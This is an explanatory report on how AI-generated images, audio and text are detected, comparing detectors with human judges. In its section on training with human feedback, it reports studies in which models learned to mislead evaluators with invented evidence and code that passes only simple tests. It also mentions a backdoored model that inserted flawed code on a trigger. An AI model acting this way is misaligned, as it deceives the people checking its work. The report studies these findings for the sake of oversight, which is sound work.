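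Afchar and colleagues go further and call the artefacts "solely architecture dependent", which is too strong if it includes their size. The peaks differed slightly in height across the four DAC models, as expected if the kernel affects their size. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) lists three sources of unwanted tones: the random starting weights, uneven overlap between neighbouring copies of the kernel, and the loss. Corrections from perceptual and adversarial losses pass back through another network's convolutions, and that backward step is itself a transposed convolution. The losses that developers use to make outputs look or sound right can therefore add high-frequency patterns too.

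The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's architecture, and Liu and Liu worked them out for two speech generators. OpenVoice produces 22,050 samples per second using strides of 8, 8, 2 and 2, and its third layer can leave a peak at 5,512.5 Hz. CosyVoice2 builds its final waveform from short overlapping frames, one every four samples at 24,000 samples per second, so anything constant from frame to frame repeats at 6 kHz. An earlier layer also leaves a component at 2 kHz, which the framing can copy to 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 kHz. A set of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings had narrow peaks near 6 and 10 kHz.

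A detector that relies on peaks can therefore fail when developers change a generator's architecture. Afchar and colleagues trained a simple one on songs from Suno and from one version of Udio, another commercial generator. It detected every test song from those versions, but only 40% of the songs from a different version of Udio. They suspect the company had changed the architecture. A much larger network in another study reportedly detected 96% of the songs from that different version, so those songs probably contain other kinds of traces.

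In images, too, the traces depend on the generator's design. Nebioglu and colleagues compared four inpainting systems and measured how much each one changed the background. Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose latent has four numbers per position, changed it most, and the frequency-based detector was right 95% of the time. FLUX.1, with 16 numbers per position, changed it less, and accuracy was 88%. RePaint, which works directly on pixels, doesn't change the background, and accuracy was 55%, close to guessing. These results fit the idea that a latent with more numbers per position loses less of the image, but the four systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish it.

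A generator without an autoencoder can still leave traces. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that its detector had the most trouble with a model that generates pixels directly, and almost perfectly distinguished real pictures from those made by every latent diffusion model in the test. But it also detected pictures from two GANs, which lack the autoencoder that latent diffusion models use, and from Google's Imagen 3, which comes from a line of pixel-based models. The researchers suggest that detection depends on the particular upsampling method and how many examples of it the detector has seen in training.

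Some image traces are also far more specific to one model than the peaks in audio are. A latent diffusion model can only output pictures that its decoder can produce, and encoding and decoding such a picture again changes it less than it would change a real photograph. *Déjà VAE* (2026) turns this difference into a score that needs no training. The score worked with the generator's own decoder but caught far fewer generated images with a nearly identical version of it. Even a little extra training can disrupt this trace because the pictures a decoder can produce depend on all of its weights, whereas the audio peaks depend only on the strides and so remain after retraining.

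## Does text tuned to human readers become easier for machines to flag?

The traces that identify AI-written text lie mostly in its choice of words, since text has no pixels or sound samples for a decoder network to distort. Developers tune that choice for human readers by restricting which words a language model may pick as it writes, and by training the model further on people's judgements of its answers. Restricting the words can make the text harder for people to recognise as AI-written but easier for programs to flag. Most of the evidence on training with human judgements points the same way, but it is harder to interpret because such training changes many things at once.

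### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A separate procedure, called the decoding strategy, then picks one. The simplest strategy picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 3% is picked 3% of the time.

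Random draws sometimes pick bad tokens because the many unlikely tokens have a significant combined probability. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chose from about 50,000 tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them would be poor choices. If the worst tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 192-token passage will contain about two of them on average, and about 85% of such passages will contain at least one. Readers quickly notice the odd or contradictory phrases that result.

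Developers therefore cut off the unlikely tokens. At each step the program keeps a set S of tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

p′(y) = p(y) ÷ (sum of p over S), for each token y in S

In top-k sampling, S is the k most likely tokens. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, S is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, so its size changes with the context. S may need only one or two tokens after "The Eiffel Tower is in" but hundreds after "She bought a".

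Cutting unlikely tokens removes good words along with bad ones, since people regularly use words that a model rates as unlikely. If the remaining set S holds 80% of the probability, each token in it becomes 1.25 times as likely as before. Over many steps, common words become too common, which readers don't notice but a program can find by counting.

### Students and a classifier on GPT-2 text

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested how well people and programs could detect text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large. They generated passages using top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and no truncation. For each strategy, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model for analysing text, on up to 250,000 generated passages and as many excerpts from web pages. The web pages came from the same source as GPT-2's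 training data, so the classifier could not rely on a difference in genre.

The human raters were university students who had worked through ten examples as a group. They saw the first 16 tokens of a passage and guessed whether a person or a program had written it. Then they saw twice as much and guessed again, until they had seen all 192 tokens. The table gives accuracy at full length, where random guessing would score 50%. The third column gives the accuracy of a simpler classifier that receives only how many times each token occurs.

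| Decoding strategy | Fine-tuned BERT | Word counts only | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| No truncation | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The students had the most trouble detecting top-k text, which BERT detected most easily. A method that only counted words beat the students on this text by 15 percentage points. The 500 most common tokens made up to 80% of top-k text, while in human text it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share.

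The students did better on nucleus text than on untruncated text, even though untruncated text contains the most odd words and should have been the easiest to detect. Chance could easily explain this six-point gap, since there were only 50 generated passages per strategy, with at most three ratings each. The classifier's results for these two strategies were also mixed, with slightly higher accuracy on nucleus text but a higher AUC on untruncated text (0.92 against 0.89). The experiment therefore supports a contrast between top-k and the other strategies, rather than a steady trade-off in which more truncation always makes text easier for machines to detect and harder for people.

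The students also varied widely in accuracy, and the best were right at least 85% of the time. Crowd workers who had not seen the ten examples scored about 50%, although they may have differed from the students in other ways.

The classifier could fail on text generated with a different sampling strategy from the one it was trained on. When Ippolito and colleagues trained it on top-k text and tested it on untruncated text, its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 43%, which is worse than guessing. A classifier that has learned to look for too many common words will probably take many rare words as a sign of a human author. Training on untruncated text and testing on top-k text gave 48%. Training on nucleus text transferred much better, giving at least 78% accuracy on all three strategies.

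### Decoding settings and newer detectors

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, ran a larger test with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, and 37 decoding settings. Two of their detectors need no labelled examples. One of these, Binoculars, uses a pair of language models and computes

B = (average surprisal of the tokens in the text) ÷ (average surprisal the models would expect)

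The surprisal of a token is −log of the probability that the first model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The expected value is the average surprisal the first model would assign to tokens drawn from the second model's predictions. Dividing by this value adjusts for passages in which any next word would be hard to predict. Human text tends to score higher because people choose more surprising words. A passage with an average surprisal of 2.0 and an expected value of 2.5 scores 0.8. Binoculars flags it because the cut-off in this test is about 0.9.

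As with GPT-2, heavier truncation made the text easier to detect. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.99 on text from the tightest top-k setting and 0.64 on text from the loosest. With some other settings the AUC fell below 0.01 because the generated text was even more surprising than human writing, which reversed the ranking. A second cut-off for suspiciously high scores would have caught this text. At some settings the other detector, Fast-DetectGPT, could barely distinguish generated text from human writing, with an AUC close to 0.5.

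Dubois and colleagues describe the output at many of the settings where detectors failed as nonsensical, so a reader would often notice what the detectors missed. They also observe that too little variety produces repetition that feels artificial, which suggests that too much truncation can make text sound unnatural to readers. They did not test either point with human raters.

A trained classifier was much more robust to changes in decoding. When the training data included text from all 37 settings, its accuracy was at least 95% on each. But its average accuracy dropped to 72% when the researchers replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from a different collection, apparently because it had learned a good deal about one set of human authors.

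### How accurate text detectors are in 2026

Text from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is useful for measuring false positives, because almost every flag on it is a mistake. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test of Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 web pages archived before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged two pages (0.01%), while an open detector from the same company flagged 1,593 (7.9%).

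The researchers set the open detector's cut-off to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts. On the old web pages, the false positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered within websites, which is consistent with page templates triggering the detector. A detector's false positive rate on a benchmark can therefore be far lower than its rate on the material an overseer checks.

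The leading commercial detectors also do well on text from recent models. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models, though with a sample of 200 human texts, the true false positive rate could still be about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely labeled application essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident ones.

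Detectors do much worse outside ordinary English prose. Pangram 4 caught about 71% of generated texts in a set of other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free public detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human passages. That detector also tended to give human text higher AI scores than machine text, so moving its cut-off would not have helped. Mathematics is difficult too, perhaps because a proof leaves less freedom in word choice. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the best of several shallow classifiers caught only 31% of proofs by leading models when its threshold was set to flag at most one human proof in a thousand.

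Editing makes it harder to classify a text as human or AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When AI had lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Those flags are correct as evidence that AI touched the text, but they become false accusations if they are taken to mean that a person didn't do the work. Professional editing, which changes the style but not the author, can also change detectors' scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after such editing and found shifts large enough to matter in practice for 7 of 13 detectors.

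### Readers who have learned the signs

Some people now recognise AI text about as well as the best detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked paid readers to judge English non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half from language models given the same titles. Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their d′ was roughly 0.1, meaning they could barely tell the two apart, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.2.

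The researchers gave the readers no training or feedback. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to make them harder to recognise. Binoculars, at its strictest setting, caught 40% of the AI articles. In their explanations, the readers most often cited words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by formulaic structures. Readers without this experience took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

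The study had only five readers. The researchers first found one very accurate reader and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, so the result shows what some experienced readers can do, not what a typical chatbot user can. All the models date from 2024, and one of the five readers caught only 17% of the articles from the newest, o1-pro. Still, the result means that people who have learned what to look for can perceive part of the statistical trace in text.

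### Training on what people prefer

Many of those overused words may come from the way developers train chatbots. A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from the web. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. One widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with raters who see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by minimising

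loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where r is the score the network gives an answer, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. They then adjust the language model to maximise r − β × D, where D measures how far its output has moved from that of the starting model and β sets the penalty for moving.

Tuning a model to human readers can amplify a very slight preference. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, identified words that a small Llama model used much more after post-training than before, when continuing the same scientific abstracts. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then showed people 30 pairs of generated abstracts, matched for length and content, in which one version had many of these words and the other few. Across 4,039 ratings, people preferred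 the version with more of them 52.4% of the time.

A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a reward difference of log(52.4 ÷ 47.6), or about 0.096. If training reached the exact maximum of the objective above, it would multiply the odds of the preferred version by e^(0.096/β), which is about 2.6 when β is 0.1 and more than 100 when β is 0.02. Real training is messier, and these values of β are only illustrations, but training can in principle turn a preference too weak for a rater to notice into a large statistical excess. Even then, "nuanced" appears only 51.4 times per million words, or about once in 20,000, so a detector gains its advantage by combining many such differences. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the post-trained model used significantly more than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them more than the human scientists did.

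Detectors flag text from post-trained models far more often than text from base models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained text and 9.2% of the base text, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Post-training includes much besides training on human ratings, so this comparison cannot show how much RLHF contributes to the difference.

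The gap may also reflect the detectors' training data, since developers have strong reason to train them on chatbot output. Base model text also contains detectable patterns. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a single detector trained on text from eight variants of one model, from the base model to several post-trained versions, and it performed consistently across all of them.

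Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, came closer to isolating RLHF by testing a Llama model before fine-tuning, after training on example answers, and after RLHF. On general instructions, the text became easier to detect at each stage. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.80 to 0.91, and GPTZero's from 0.59 to 0.70 to 0.81. On technical questions, many of which involved computer code, RLHF reduced both detectors' AUC. The paper's conclusion that RLHF makes text more detectable therefore holds for only one of its two tasks. On that task, the answers also grew longer at each stage, which may explain part of the increase because detectors work better on longer text. Each test used only 100 generated texts and 100 human ones, so the separate effect of human feedback remains uncertain.

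### Rewarding answers that look right

The differences so far have been in style, and an essay with too many common words can still be accurate. But raters also judge substance, and they make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves it, and the reward that training maximises. Developers would like all three to match, but they usually base the reward on human approval because checking every answer thoroughly would cost too much. If evaluators tend to accept confident arguments with hidden flaws, the reward will favour such arguments, and training can increase approval without improving correctness.

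To test this, Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Human evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge the program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 computing and engineering students for the programming task. They paid more for correct judgements and did not tell evaluators whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

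For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The programming result is therefore based on a substitute for human feedback, although this reward agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

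| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' accuracy fell below chance. Evaluators tried just as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than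 reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

After RLHF, wrong answers on the reading task contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. The models had about 7 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this effect, but not how large the effect is in current systems.

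### Where machine checks caught the errors

The programming task had a suite averaging 34 tests per problem, which the evaluators did not have. Wrong programs from the initial model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests and still fail the full suite. In one example, the program from the RLHF model passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full suite, while the initial model's program passed 58% of the suite.

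Unlike with style, RLHF did not make wrong programs easier for a machine to find. The full test suite could still find them because training had rewarded passing only its two simplest tests, and a model trained on more of the suite might have learned to pass those tests too. Unlike a surprisal score, a failed test is also something a person can check, by running the program on the same input and looking at the result.

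Checking the model's internal activity did not work. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a network's internal signals, to detect when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing flawed code, and it achieved an AUC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues built an improved version and applied it to their own model's wrong programs, where it did little better than guessing. The sabotaged model had learned to insert flaws whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Nobody had trained the RLHF model to do this, so its errors may have left no similar internal signal.

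## How do people and detectors compare on the same material?

People have become much worse at recognising AI images as the generators have improved. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, but 54%, close to chance, for models released since 2025. It is harder to establish how far ahead detectors are, because scores depend heavily on which pictures researchers choose and how they count the answers.

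### Unaided people

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, tested how well 1,276 people could tell synthetic images, sound recordings and video from real ones. To imitate a social media feed, they showed items one after another at a normal browsing pace. Participants got no feedback and did not know what share of the items was synthetic. They were right 51.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

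| Material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images | 49.4% |
| Video without sound | 50.7% |
| Sound only | 53.7% |
| Video with sound | 54.5% |

These averages hide a strong leaning towards "real". Participants correctly classified 64.6% of genuine items but only 38.8% of items with synthetic content. Their hit rate was therefore 38.8% and their false alarm rate 35.4%, which gives

d′ = z(0.388) − z(0.354) = −0.28 − (−0.37) = 0.09

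The criterion c is about 0.33, so people needed fairly strong evidence before they called something synthetic. With a d′ this low, telling them to be more suspicious would make them flag more fakes, but also almost as many additional genuine items.

Listeners did slightly better with speech in a language they knew well (55.3%) than in a foreign one (52.3%). Sound also helped with video, raising accuracy on the same 30 clips from 50.7% to 55.9%. Older participants did worse than younger ones, especially when the material included sound.

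People who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those unfamiliar with it scored 51.1%. But with text, frequent chatbot users did far better than other readers, possibly because they had spent many hours with AI text, whereas people can feel familiar with deepfakes from reading about them.

All of Cooke and colleagues' synthetic items dated from before 2023, so people might do even worse with current ones. But the age of the generators can't explain every difference between studies, because Das reports a much higher figure for early Midjourney images, which date from around the same time. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz. Kellogg Insight reports that participants in research led by Matthew Groh correctly judged about five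 out of six images. Results can vary widely with the images researchers select, because some contain extra fingers or oddly smooth skin and others have no visible mistake. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, the published version of Cooke and colleagues' study, suggests that the viewing conditions of a social media feed also make people less accurate.

The same problem affects comparisons between people and detectors. TechSpot compares the online quiz result with a reported 95% success rate for a detector that Microsoft was developing. The difference of more than 30 percentage points measures the detector's advantage only if the detector was tested on the same images in the same form.

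### A shared test for people and detectors

*MIRROR* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces Human-AIGI, a benchmark for comparing people and detectors directly. It has over 30,000 images from 27 generators. The 50 participants included lay users, computer vision experts with no training in forgery, and specialists in detecting AI images. They judged whether each image was real or generated, without outside help. The researchers also recorded participants' response times and their ratings, from 1 to 4, of how real each image seemed.

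Their own detector, MIRROR, compares an image with patterns from real photographs. It works in three steps.

1. A pretrained vision network converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers, F.
2. MIRROR rebuilds F as a weighted mix, F̂, of at most 128 stored patterns. It has 4,096 of these, which it learned from 200,000 real photographs.
3. A classifier examines the difference F − F̂, along with how clearly the patch matched the stored patterns. Patches from real photographs should be easier to rebuild.

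All the generated images in the classifier's training data came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is not among the benchmark's 27 generators. The benchmark therefore tests whether the classifier can recognise images from models whose output it was not trained on.

The detector MIRROR scored 89.6%, compared with 88.3% for vision experts and 76.9% for lay users. Liu and colleagues describe its accuracy as approaching that of the detection specialists, so they do not claim that it beat the best people. How detectors compare with people on this test depends on the detector. DDA scored 88.1%, about the same as the vision experts, while FatFormer scored only 14.4%.

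These percentages seem to measure accuracy on generated images alone, although Liu and colleagues call MIRROR's 89.6% "balanced accuracy", which averages accuracy on real images and accuracy on generated ones. FatFormer scored 0.1% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image. Even a detector that called every image real would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it would be right about all the real ones.

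If so, they do not show how well MIRROR separates the two classes. With a hit rate of 89.6%, d′ would be 2.9 if the false alarm rate were 5%, but only 1.8 if it were 30%. MIRROR was accurate on other benchmarks that include real photographs, so it does not label every image as generated. Still, its 1.3-point lead over the vision experts could come from answering "generated" more readily than they do.

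### Were the difficult images imperceptible?

Liu and colleagues also selected a "human-imperceptible" subset, on which MIRROR scored 89.5%. An image x belongs to it if

S(x) ≥ τ or RT(x) > μ + σ

where S is its realism score, τ is the cut-off for seeming real, and RT is the response time. The mean response time is μ, and σ is the standard deviation. A generated image thus qualifies if it looked real to people or if they took unusually long to answer, even if they then answered correctly.

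"Imperceptible" is too strong a word for this. Someone who hesitates and then correctly rejects an image may well have perceived something wrong with it. People also became faster and more confident with these difficult images when they had real images to compare them with, so the relevant difference was probably already visible, and people had failed to notice it or had not known what it meant. The experiment identified images that people found difficult, but it did not measure detection thresholds, so it can't show that the differences were too weak to see.

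Selecting images because people misjudged them makes people look less accurate than they are. Suppose 1,000 generated images are equally difficult, and one person judges each image with an 80% chance of being right. About 200 judgements will be wrong. If researchers collect those 200 images into a "hard" set, the original human accuracy on it is 0%, but new viewers would get about 80% of them right. Averaging several people's judgements of each image reduces this effect, but a fair comparison would show the selected images to new people.

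MIRROR's average was almost unchanged, but there were also large differences between generators. Its score on images from Google's Imagen 4 fell from 63.5% overall to 52.5% on the difficult subset. The average gives each generator equal weight, however many of its images are in the subset. Every detector's score on the difficult images from one small model, show-o2-1.5B, is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven such images. MIRROR detected all of them, and that result counts as much towards its 89.5% average as its result on Imagen 4.

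The average scores for the six generators that Liu and colleagues list as closed-source are less favourable. UnivFD in this table is an older detector based on a general-purpose vision model.

| Detector | All images from the six generators | Difficult subset |
|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 81.1% | 74.3% |
| DDA | 80.9% | 72.9% |
| UnivFD | 74.9% | 76.5% |

For these generators, the images that people found difficult were also harder for the two most accurate detectors, but UnivFD's accuracy did not drop on them. Human difficulty therefore predicts the mistakes of some detectors but not all.

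### When people and detectors lose the same cue

Nebioglu and colleagues tested more directly whether people and machines rely on the same evidence. They asked 153 people to judge real photographs, ordinary AI edits, and AI edits without the trace that a decoder normally leaves across the whole picture. Each person saw 20 images, one at a time in random order, with no feedback or time limit.

Participants were right about 71.6% of the real photographs, so their false alarm rate was 28.4%. Combined with the hit rates already mentioned, 63.8% for ordinary edits and 56.2% for edits without the global trace, this gives

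ordinary edits: z(0.638) − z(0.284) = 0.35 − (−0.57) = 0.92

edits without the trace: z(0.562) − z(0.284) = 0.16 − (−0.57) = 0.73

Both calculations use the same false alarm rate, and participants did not know which kind of image would come next. The fall in d′ therefore reflects weaker evidence in the images rather than greater reluctance to answer "edited".

People correctly flagged 56.2% of the edited images and wrongly flagged 28.4% of the real photographs, so they were about twice as likely to flag an edit as a real photograph. The researchers describe the 56.2% as close to guessing and compare it with the roughly 55% accuracy of several detectors. However, the 56.2% covers only edited images, while the detectors' accuracies are for an even mix of real and edited images. Averaging people's accuracy on real and edited images gives a figure that can be compared with the detectors' accuracies.

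| Observer | Real images and ordinary edits | Real images and edits without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67.7% | 63.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |

Hive Moderation and Sightengine are commercial detectors, and B-Free is a research detector designed to avoid misleading cues in its training data. With the trace present, all three did far better than people. Without it, the commercial detectors did worse than people, whose accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. B-Free remained ahead overall, but its accuracy was only about 56% on the 76% of benchmark images where the edit covered at most a fifth of the picture. The study supports the claim that both people and detectors use the trace, but the commercial detectors depended on it much more.

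People's dependence on the trace also varied with what the photograph showed. In photographs of faces where the edit was outside the face, participants recognised 70.6% of ordinary edits but only 55.1% once the trace was gone. In indoor scenes without faces, the figures were 57.9% and 57.3%, so losing the trace had little effect on whatever evidence people used there.

Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that human review is not an independent safety net. Overseers add a human reviewer to a detector hoping that each will catch what the other misses. The detector Hive Moderation missed about 17% of ordinary edits, and people missed about 36%. If their mistakes were independent, about 6% of the edits would get past both. If people missed every edit that the detector missed, about 17% would get past both, and the reviewer would catch no additional edits.

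An overseer cannot tell from the averages whether people and detectors failed on the same images, and would need both sets of answers for each image. The results for faces give some reason to expect overlap, since people and detectors both lost accuracy when the researchers removed the same trace.

### Teaching people to use what they see

People can also improve without better eyesight or a detector. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained participants to pay attention to six general qualities of a face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They did not explicitly tell participants how to use these qualities to judge whether a face was real.

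Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that every participant improved after training and that the best reached near-perfect accuracy. A team in Canada repeated the study with new participants and found a similar improvement. The training also worked online, so it would be cheap to give to many people.

The university says the training works because AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. According to Scientific American, a generator builds a new face partly from patterns shared by the faces in its training data, so the result is often closer to an average face.

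A cue that people interpret backwards can still be informative. For example, if someone always picks the more symmetrical face in a pair as the real one and is right 30% of the time, they could use the same cue to be right 70% of the time by picking the less symmetrical face. A milder version of this mistake could explain why Cooke and colleagues' participants scored 46.6% on images of faces, which is below chance.

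The faces in Dawel and colleagues' study all came from StyleGAN, a family of GANs that specialises in realistic portraits, and the researchers have yet to test whether the training works on faces from other generators. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, gives a reason to doubt that it does. Hyperrealism means that people judge AI faces to be real more often than they do genuine photographs. Gauthier used poor-quality webcam photographs of real faces and ChatGPT-4o faces generated in a similar style. The results suggest that hyperrealism depends on context and that the averageness of AI faces does not fully explain it. If a user can ask for an unflattering webcam picture, a trained observer may no longer be able to rely on attractiveness as a clue.

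Researchers also disagree about the older method of teaching people to look for specific mistakes, such as malformed hands. Dawel and colleagues call it largely ineffective. But *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports that 32 intelligence analysts became better at telling real from generated images after a 30-minute session on such mistakes. All the analysts took the training, so practice from the first round of judgements may account for some of the improvement. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) describes a study of 664 people in which five minutes of training improved detection of AI faces.

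The choice of images may explain part of the disagreement. The analysts judged scenes of varying complexity, and a generator has more chances to make a visible mistake in a crowded scene than in a single portrait. Looking for visible mistakes will also become less useful as generators make fewer of them. Training people to judge by general impressions may stay useful longer, but only if new generators keep producing faces that are unusually symmetrical or attractive.

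## What do detectors respond to, and how long does the signal last?

Nobody can tell from a detector's score alone which feature produced it. A program that separates generated pictures from photographs with 99% accuracy may be measuring traces of a decoder, malformed hands or the file format. Which of these it measures matters once somebody resizes the picture, posts it online or uses a newer generator to make another.

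### Useful features and robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studies inputs that have been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The paper distinguishes how well a feature predicts a label from how well it still predicts it after small changes to the input.

For AI detection, let the label y be +1 for a generated image and −1 for a genuine one. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if

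E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above 0, where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above 0. Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to the image, usually ones that people would not notice, and the minimum picks the change that damages the feature most.

Suppose f measures a faint grid in the pixels, and averages 0.8 for generated images and −0.8 for genuine ones. If y is 1 for generated images and −1 for genuine ones, the average of y × f(x) is 0.8, so the feature is useful. If somebody trying to defeat the detector can always move f by 1 in the wrong direction with an invisible change, the average drops to −0.2 and the grid becomes misleading evidence.

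Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn from such features alone. They made tiny changes to each training picture that pushed a classifier towards the next class on a list of ten, then labelled the picture as that class. To a person, every label looked wrong, with pictures of cats labelled "deer". A new network trained on these pictures still classified about 44% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The features people can see would have taught it the wrong classes, so it must have learned from features that people don't notice.

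Later work narrowed the conclusion. Replies in the journal *Distill* the same year showed that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, and that robust features had leaked into another version of the experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were far less useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. They regard these features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

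The definition of robustness also assumes an opponent who picks the worst change for every image. Ordinary compression isn't aimed at any detector, so a trace can fail this test and still survive most everyday handling. A trace can also pass the test and be lost to a common change that the definition excludes because people notice it. For example, playing a song 10% faster is easy to hear, but it is common and can defeat a detector.

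### Visible flaws and image detectors

*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that seven existing detectors, tested on pictures from 13 generators, were not consistently better on pictures with visible flaws than on pictures without any. Their accuracy also did not vary significantly with image quality. The test used a benchmark called X-AIGD, for which twelve annotators outlined the flaws they could see in about 3,000 generated pictures, such as warped edges, garbled lettering and impossible reflections.

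The researchers also made heat maps that estimate which parts of a picture pushed a detector towards "generated". They compared these with the annotators' outlines using intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The overlap ranged from 0.4% to 9.0%, compared with 27% for a network trained on the annotations.

Four of the seven detectors were close to guessing on these pictures, with accuracies between 48.6% and 53.0%, so we can learn little from their heat maps about how a working detector operates. The two most accurate detectors, which are more informative, were right 82.5% and 76.5% of the time, with overlaps of 9.0% and 2.9% respectively. Heat maps are also only approximate, and they are less suited to evidence that has no particular location, such as a decoder's trace, which can cover the whole picture.

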